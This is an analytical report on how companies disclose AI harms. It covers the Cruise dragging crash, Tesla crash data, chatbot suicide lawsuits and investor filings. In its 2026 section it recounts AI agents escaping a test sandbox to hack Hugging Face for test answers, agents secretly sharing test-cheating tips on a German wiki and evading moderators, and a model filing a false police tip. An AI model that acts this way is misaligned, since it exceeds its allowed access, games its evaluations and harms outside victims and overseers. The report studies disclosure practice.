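These percentages are rough. The cases come mainly from news reports, which over-represent famous companies and miss private payments. A language model did most of the classification, and its labels matched those of human coders 87 percent of the time, so its errors could noticeably change the percentage for a category as small as compensation. Many of the cases also had no obvious person to pay. Even so, Xiao and colleagues are very likely right that companies talk about a harm far more often than they pay for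 it.

### An early offer compared with a lawsuit

Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier example learns that its chatbot's bad advice put a customer in hospital. Her bills and lost wages total $30,000. If she sues, she has a 50% chance of winning $60,000, of which her lawyer would take a third. On average she would receive 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000, perhaps after several years. The pharmacy would pay $40,000 to defend itself whatever the result, so the lawsuit would cost it an average of 0.5 × $60,000 + $40,000 = $70,000.

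Any offer between 20 and 70 leaves both of them better off. If the pharmacy offers 30, she recovers her whole loss and the pharmacy saves 40. The pharmacy could also pay 5 for independent legal advice to protect her from a bad offer, and it would still save 35. Hospital programs work on this principle, and most of the saving comes from legal fees.

But she may not know that the chatbot made a mistake. If there is a one in ten chance that she finds out and sues, silence costs the pharmacy 7 on average, while an honest offer costs 30. The offer is cheaper only if the chance of a lawsuit is above 30/70, or about 43 percent.

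The problem grows with the number of victims. If a hundred customers received the same advice and suffered the same loss, the pharmacy could pay 3,000 in offers or an average of 700 in total for ten lawsuits. Michigan's results therefore apply best to AI harms that victims would have noticed anyway, such as a crash. For hidden harms, early offers probably need a law requiring companies to notify the people affected.

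### Confidential settlements

A company can also compensate one victim and pay her to keep quiet. If the pharmacy pays the first customer who sues an extra 50 to say nothing, it saves money if her silence prevents even one other lawsuit. She is better off, but the other ninety-nine customers are less likely to learn what happened to them.

Settlements routinely require secrecy, even in medicine. William Sage and colleagues (2015) reviewed 124 malpractice settlements by the University of Texas system and found that 110 included a nondisclosure promise, which always covered the terms and the amount. Nearly half of the 110 also barred the patient from discussing the facts of the claim, and about a quarter barred reports to regulators. Under such terms, a hospital could admit everything to the patient and still keep others from learning from the case.

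AI companies settle privately too. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, agreed to settle lawsuits from several families who blamed the chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. The companies did not publish the terms.

Some secrecy in a settlement is reasonable. A grieving family may not want strangers to know what it received, and a company may pay more if the amount won't be used as a benchmark in the next case. Neither reason requires hiding how the system failed. A law could let the parties conceal names and amounts while voiding any promise to keep the cause from regulators or other victims. Since 1990, agreements that conceal a public hazard have been unenforceable under Florida law, though parties can still dispute which faults count as hazards.

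### No-fault funds

Some victims can't realistically sue, because they can't prove carelessness or their claim is too small to interest a lawyer. A no-fault fund pays people who can show that a certain kind of event injured them, regardless of who was to blame.

New Zealand has compensated accident victims regardless of fault since 1974 and in return bars most lawsuits over their injuries. For many years, though, patients often had to show that a health professional had made an error, which gave doctors a reason to resist their claims. A 2005 reform removed that requirement. The United States has a narrower program for vaccine injuries, financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The program presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time.

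In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a compensation fund for damage caused by robots, alongside compulsory insurance. In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), the legal scholar Tracy Pearl proposed a fund, modeled on the vaccine program, for crashes of driverless cars. Cars suit the idea well because a crash is easy to recognize and leaves physical evidence. The injuries that a chatbot or a loan-screening model presumably causes would be much harder to list, and the fund would still have to decide whether the system had caused a particular person's loss.

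A fund would make it safer for a company to tell a victim what happened, since admitting a mistake would no longer decide who pays. The effect on reporting depends on how companies contribute. If each pays according to the claims against it, every disclosed harm raises its bill, which gives it a reason to hide some. If all pay a flat rate for each user, disclosure doesn't raise their payments, but a careless company pays no more than a careful one. The flat rate is probably better for getting reports, if a regulator can separately penalize companies that don't fix the faults they disclose.

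## What makers of driverless cars, chatbots and other products have disclosed

People who see a crash may not learn what the car's software did. The best-documented example involves Cruise, a driverless taxi company that was about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM). After a crash in 2023, the two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise employees had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state of California. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors.

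### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said in a statement that the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact.

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed otherwise, and its managers spent the night trying to correct the story. "We are under siege," one of them wrote. The press release they published at 12:53 a.m. didn't mention the dragging because its writers didn't know about it yet.

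At 3:45 a.m., engineer Matt Wood told colleagues in a Cruise chat channel that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this. At 6:45, senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement but decided against it because, one participant recalled, Cruise would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement".

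### What Cruise told each audience

| Audience | What Cruise told it on 3 October | How the dragging came to its attention |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Showed the full video and discussed the dragging, according to employees | From Cruise, the same day |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Played a video that cut out, then sent the full video | From the video |
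| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Played a video; the two sides dispute how much of it | From another agency, according to the DMV |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Said the car had stopped at once, the commission alleges | Received the video on 19 October |
| Reporters | Showed a short video and said the car had stopped at once | From a local politician, in Forbes on 6 October |

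The Cruise employees who briefed NHTSA knew the dragging mattered. Their preparation notes call it the "biggest issue candidly", and they had an answer ready in case anyone asked. They planned to play the full video without describing the dragging themselves. But Wood's home internet connection kept failing, the regulators didn't see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

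About an hour later, Cruise filed the written crash report that a federal order requires. Cruise had to provide "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form, but it left out the dragging. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft didn't add the missing detail. The paralegal also filed the ten-day update, stating that there was nothing new. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so. By then, NHTSA had had a video of the dragging for a month.

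The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting say Wood played the full video, though with interruptions. An examination of his computer was inconclusive, but Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably at least tried to play it in full. Two employees said they had heard that a colleague at the meeting was relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

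The commission's allegation is based on a phone call on 3 October, according to Fortune (2023). Cruise employees say the commission declined an offer to see the full video. Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the commission, swore that nobody at Cruise had offered her the video and that Cruise sent it only in response to her data request. Both accounts could be true, since she spoke only about her own communications.

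Cruise was least candid with reporters. For hours after senior staff knew about the dragging, the company kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, and several outlets published this. On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging, and Cruise chose not to answer because it didn't want another round of coverage. Its head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may be legally correct, but it doesn't excuse giving reporters a false account.

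### The law firm's report and the criminal charge

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It said the evidence it had seen so far didn't establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. When Cruise published the report in January 2024, it acknowledged having "failed to live up to the justifiable expectations of regulators", IoT World Today reported.

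Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors may have had more evidence than the law firm, and companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the two findings can be reconciled. But someone who read only the law firm's report would have thought Cruise was merely incompetent. The lawyers worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators, so they heard only one side of each disputed meeting.

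The report is still unusually candid. It names executives, quotes their private messages and contradicts the company's statements to the press. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from it, and Cruise would probably have kept it secret if the company had not needed to regain its regulators' trust.

### What concealment cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It gave two reasons: the car's behavior suggested that Cruise's other cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had failed to disclose that the car had moved again. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Newsday.

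Cruise's fines were small. It had offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000, and in a ruling the CPUC asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, or $112,500 in total. Cruise eventually paid that amount, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum. NHTSA's *Consent Order* added $1.5 million in September 2024, and the criminal case added $500,000.

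These fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million to $12 million (Fortune, 2024). Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). That is about $9.5 million a day, so the fines equaled a little over five hours of losses.

The cost of honesty is harder to estimate. The woman would have had a claim either way, and the DMV's first reason for the suspension would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning. But if full disclosure had added $3 million to what the dragging would have cost Cruise anyway, perhaps by bringing the suspension forward three weeks, the fines alone would not have made disclosure worthwhile, even if exposure had been certain.

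Cruise was almost certain to be found out. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, a contractor had taken more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, and several public agencies had seen the full video by the end of the next day. A company carefully weighing its interests would probably have told the DMV, because it needed the department's goodwill to expand. Cruise's choices look more like those of tired people trying to avoid another day of bad headlines. The threat of a larger fine might not have changed what they did that morning, but it might have led the company to put a senior lawyer in charge of crash reports beforehand.

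The suspension and the loss of trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines. Its leaders lost their jobs and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*. GM stopped funding its driverless taxis in December 2024, citing high costs, slow development and competition, so the collapse should not be counted entirely as a penalty for concealment.

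Prosecutors also treated Cruise more leniently for cooperating. They agreed to defer the case for three years, partly because Cruise had published its internal investigation and shared privileged documents. Cruise had offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, cooperation that late should earn little leniency.

NHTSA's other demands may have been more useful than its fine. Cruise had to review its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For two years it also had to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days, the kind of information regulators need to notice a problem before it injures someone.

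### Tesla, Waymo and crash data

Witnesses could see the Cruise car move, but when a driver shares control with software, witnesses to a crash can't see what the software was doing. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

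In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing key data about the crash. Their expert recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly thought it didn't have the data. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

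The jury decided who was responsible for the crash, so its verdict doesn't show that Tesla hid the data deliberately. But the case shows that even when a harm is very visible, the company may be the only one that can easily check its cause, since most crash victims couldn't afford the expert who recovered the data.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes crash rates per million miles for several levels of severity, compares them with estimates for human drivers, and lets anyone download the data. For years, the main crash figure Tesla published was the number of miles its customers drove per crash with Autopilot on. This figure makes the software look safer than it is, because people use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. In late 2025, Tesla began giving separate figures for highways and other roads.

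In 2025, Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential, while Waymo's were public. Cruise had left the dragging of a pedestrian out of this part of the form. Without the descriptions, an outsider can count a company's crashes but can't tell whether its cars caused them. Openness is easier for a company whose figures look good, as Waymo's do and as the unraveling argument predicts, and Waymo chooses its own comparison with human drivers.

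### Chatbots and people in distress

A chatbot can contribute to a death without bystanders noticing its role, because the main evidence is a private conversation that the company can read but the family may not know about.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare.

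The company deserves credit for publishing those numbers, which nobody outside it could have produced. But they describe the condition of users rather than the chatbot's effect on users. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help, and some may get it. To find out whether ChatGPT makes things worse, researchers would need to know what happened to users afterwards and compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

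The lawsuits, by contrast, give a lot of detail about a few people. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company did nothing to stop the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around its safeguards.

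Both sides took their numbers from the same logs, and the parents could make their case only because they had found those logs. Other families have had less access. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her and that OpenAI had refused to hand over the son's full chat history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the complaint.

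Disclosing chat logs conflicts with users' privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would not want their relatives to read. A court could have a neutral expert search the logs for the relevant conversations, which would protect most of that privacy. It is much harder to justify the company quoting from the logs in its own defense and withholding the rest.

A company may also see danger before anyone is hurt. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who went on to carry out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the account's activity didn't meet its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the attack. OpenAI later said it had loosened the threshold.

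That decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because with hundreds of millions of users, even a very accurate system for spotting future killers would flag mostly harmless people. Reporting them all to the police would itself do harm. The public learned about the ban only because the attack happened, so outsiders can't tell how many similar accounts OpenAI has closed or how often its judgment was right. The company could publish those totals without naming anyone.

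### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had to report injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades. In *More than algorithms*, David Lyell and colleagues (2023) read 266 of these reports, all about devices that use machine learning. Only 16 percent described harm to a patient. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82 percent. Mistakes in how people used the device made up 7 percent, but they were about four times as likely to involve harm.

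Algorithms may fail more often than reports show, because their errors can be hard to notice. A technician can see that a scan is blurred, but if software overlooks a tumor on a clear scan, the doctor may overlook it too. When the tumor is found a year later, it looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. A device that becomes slightly less accurate for one group of patients may never produce an event that anyone would think to report. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) studied FDA reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess their safety.

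Finding such a decline requires comparing results across many patients, which the manufacturer or a large hospital can do more easily than a regulator that waits for reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, still favor reporting systems for AI, partly because companies usually know more than regulators about the risks of their products. But a company knows more about a problem only if it has looked for it.

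### What investors learn

Publicly listed companies must tell investors about matters important enough to affect investment decisions. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often this requirement leads companies to disclose AI incidents. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies, then searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after each incident.

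| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation, but not the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most companies therefore warned that AI could cause trouble, but they almost never said that it had. Their general warnings matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024.

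The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. GM reported a $478 million adjustment connected with the suspension and restructuring of Cruise. Tesla disclosed a legal matter related to one of its 36 incidents. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

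Chincholikar and Chawla don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Securities filings exist to inform investors, and a wrong answer that hurts one customer won't affect the value of a company the size of Alphabet. The filings disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, too few to show whether severity affected disclosure. The search seems reliable, because when the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had counted as undisclosed, they found no disclosures they had missed.

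Government agencies aren't much better informed than investors. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that agencies typically learn about AI failures from the media. The AI Incident Database also relies on media reports, so all 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla counted had already attracted public attention. Their study can't measure how many harms the media never reported. If a lender's model wrongly refused several thousand people and no one compared their applications, the case would be missing from both the database and the filings.

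## Which incidents AI developers reported in 2026, and how late

Developers can find harms in their own records that no journalist has noticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran very large searches of their records and found that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Google confirmed a similar case in September. Several of the victims did not know about the break-ins until the developer told them.

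### Tests that reached real systems

Almost all of these incidents began in training, testing or internal research. Developers measure how well a model can hack by asking it to break into a practice system that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of one such test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic's and Google's practice systems were online by mistake, so their models could reach the internet without escaping. The Medicare breach came from an internal OpenAI agent that was doing research rather than a hacking test.

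Developers often run hacking tests without the safeguards they put on products, to learn what the model can do on its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on the company's released models would have blocked the behavior in its first three cases. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

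These incidents are poor evidence of how often AI products harm outsiders. Anthropic found its first three cases in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched, or about one run in 23,500. Customers give models different tasks, under different safeguards, so the rate in customer use could be much lower or higher.

The false police tip from Anthropic's model is closer to ordinary use. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that Anthropic sells the model involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, to businesses and developers. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the tip form with an invented sighting of a suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms,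 and a customer could easily leave the same gap.

The incidents are much better evidence about disclosure. In its own tests, a developer is also the deployer, so it can keep and read every transcript without intruding on a customer's privacy. If it takes months to notice a break-in under those conditions, it may well take longer to notice one that starts in a customer's account. On the other hand, a product, unlike a test, has many users who might complain.

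### Four dates for each case

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Those affected told | Public | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, including June | No date given | No date given | By 7 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
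| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| Google: three companies | May | Possibly late July | No date given | By 19 September | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not reached by 30 July) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
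| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | No date given | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | No date given | No date given | 9 October | Anthropic |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison notes that Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July.

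Both 18 June and 19 June are correct dates for the Medicare breach. According to documents that the Australian government gave parliament, it happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The documents also roughly fit OpenAI's account that it found the breach in mid-August.

Police and Anthropic agree that the model sent the false tip on 18 July. The visa applications are less well documented. Claude models filed one US visa application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's website, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department hadn't processed any of them when they were discovered.

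Google's dates are the least certain. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May during a test by an outside firm, Irregular. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. The break-ins were about four months old by then, so the two months presumably run from when Google found out, which would be late July. Irregular had also provided the environment for Anthropic's first three cases. Anthropic told the firm about them on 27 July, and by 30 July Irregular was conducting its own investigation. That may be how Google learned of the Gemini cases, but this is conjecture.

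### Slow to notice or slow to tell

The time between an incident and its disclosure consists of a detection delay, which lasts until the developer notices the incident, and a notification delay, which lasts from then until the developer tells the people affected. Better monitoring shortens the detection delay, but developers mostly choose how long to wait before notifying people, so the notification delay is better evidence of their willingness to disclose.

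OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach and another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its first three break-ins, but it notified all three organizations within three days of finding them. In both cases, public disclosure came roughly three to four months after the event, so comparing only the total delays would obscure a large difference in how the companies acted.

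In the Hugging Face case, both delays were short. About eight days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's first security alert, and another two days passed before OpenAI told Hugging Face. But it is debatable when OpenAI first noticed the problem. In late May, one of its internal teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the affected system, after which OpenAI resumed the hacking tests.

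OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. That is believable in a large company, but it means someone at OpenAI had seen warning signs about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can make its detection delay look shorter by measuring it only from when a senior person understands what happened.

Anthropic's notification delays were not obviously long, but its detection was poor. It found the fourth break-in about seven months after it happened and the false police tip after 72 days. Its July search used an AI agent, partly to publish quickly, and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

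Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond those four, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the company's October report described Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The September search may have used a narrower definition of a break-in. A company's statement that it found no more cases depends heavily on what it searched for.

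### How Australia handled the notice

The Medicare breach was disclosed to the public 97 days after it happened. OpenAI's two delays account for 83 of those days, and the Australian government had the notice for the other 14.

Services Australia checked its public inbox only once a day. Staff read OpenAI's email on Friday 11 September and began testing its claims on Monday. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), on Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber threats to the government.

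The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, according to the tabled documents reported by Information Age. Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

Some of this was reasonable. Public security inboxes receive many false alarms, so the agency had to check that the flaw was real. It also began repairs while it was still investigating. But the email said that an OpenAI model had already read files on the server, so the agency should have called OpenAI on the first day, because only OpenAI could say what else its agent had done. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government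 systems (Hollingworth, 2026).

OpenAI could have avoided much of the delay by contacting someone more senior. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September, and Marles says Altman didn't mention the breach. A message to the Signals Directorate could have shortened the delay by five days.

The invented tip went into the Philadelphia police's records, but the automatic email announcing it went to spam, so the police didn't know about the incident and couldn't have complained to Anthropic. It was lucky that they missed the email, since a detective might otherwise have followed up the tip.

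### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI said the Australian delay happened because it wanted to finish investigating before giving the affected agencies a detailed account. It has since apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI had already shown with Hugging Face that it could share findings before finishing an investigation. On 21 July, the day after it linked its models to the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The five-week wait for outsiders was defensible because Hugging Face already knew what it needed to protect itself.

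In the Medicare incident, OpenAI waited a month while it investigated before telling the victim, Services Australia. The email it then sent was only five paragraphs long, too short for a detailed account. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and may have needed some of that time to establish that its agent hadn't touched patient records. But it could have told Services Australia about the flaw in August and said it was still checking the rest.

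Early accounts are often incomplete, which is a reason to wait. Anthropic published its first report, covering three cases, six days after finding the break-ins, and added a fourth case in September. The correction was embarrassing but did little harm. If Anthropic had finished its search before telling anyone, the first three victims might have waited another six weeks to be told.

Those weeks matter to victims because a company can change stolen passwords only once it knows about the theft. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model had taken passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. OpenAI knew about a flaw in Services Australia's portal for at least 29 days before telling the agency, and someone else could have found and used it in that time.

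Philadelphia police called the delay in reporting a false tip from Anthropic's Claude "unacceptable" and stressed that homicide cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They were right to be angry, but most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic published the case 11 days after finding the tip in its logs. The more serious failure was letting a model act on random live websites and then going ten weeks without checking what it had done.

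### The German wiki

OpenAI gave a different reason for saying nothing about DseWiki, a mostly dormant German wiki about programming. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used the wiki to trade tips on cheating in their tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

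OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. It described the agents' behavior as similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and argued, correctly, that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. No US law required a report either. OpenAI could also argue that its agents hadn't broken in, since anyone may edit a wiki. But none of this explains why the moderators had to clean up after the agents without knowing whose they were, when a two-line email from OpenAI would have told them.

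OpenAI didn't say when it had found out. The researchers noticed that the edits stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, which suggests that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this doesn't fully address the employees' claim about executives.

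OpenAI also had an earlier chance to disclose the case. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar incidents. One of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. If it arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI told a regulator in confidence what it wouldn't tell Congress. If it arrived afterwards, the news coverage may have prompted it.

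### What set off each disclosure

Hugging Face's announcement came first and seems to have led to much of what followed. An internal alert started OpenAI's investigation, but Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI made the connection, so OpenAI was unlikely to stay anonymous. It still deserves some credit for naming itself a day later.

Anthropic says OpenAI's statement prompted its search, which began two days later, on 23 July. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that it also started because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic later found its fourth case while preparing transcripts for METR. The companies might not have carried out these internal reviews that summer if the victim, Hugging Face, hadn't caught the first intrusion. Few victims could have done so, but Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and it used AI models to reconstruct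 the attack.

It is less clear why OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia. It did so within days of the news about the wiki, which may be a coincidence. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government then made the breach public.

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that published its cases before anyone else did, but its decision was easier than OpenAI's. By late July OpenAI had already taken most of the bad publicity, and Anthropic could present its own incidents as milder, which it did by listing how they differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic published the police tip and the visa forms together in October. By then the White House had begun to require disclosure, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). The requirement may have influenced Anthropic's decision.

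Google disclosed its incident only when a reporter asked about it. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story and Google then confirmed it, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). It is unclear why Google waited, since it had less reason for embarrassment than OpenAI. An outside firm had run the test, and Gemini reportedly took no data.

By then Google was one of the few leading developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Customers still had no good reason to treat its silence as an admission, because they couldn't tell whether Google had searched its records. The same is true of any developer that still hasn't disclosed anything.

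## How outsiders find harms that companies do not report

Employees, users, researchers, journalists and lawyers can each find harms that a company does not report. They rely on different evidence, so the chance of detection varies greatly with the kind of harm.

### Employees and their contracts

Employees can reveal harms that left no evidence outside the company. Outside researchers found the edits on the German wiki, but only OpenAI's staff could say how long the company had known about them. Employees are much less help when nobody at the company has looked for the harm.

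Speaking up can also cost employees money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such an agreement can keep employees quiet even if no court would enforce it, because they would have to risk the money to find out.

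That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter about broad confidentiality agreements. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. Legislators have since responded in three different ways.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
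|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Not law as of August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Staff of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learns of a violation through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees; one version adds contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A suspected violation of the AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, or a violation of law |
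| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The employer or authorities; the public in some cases | Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor |
| Main remedies | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay |

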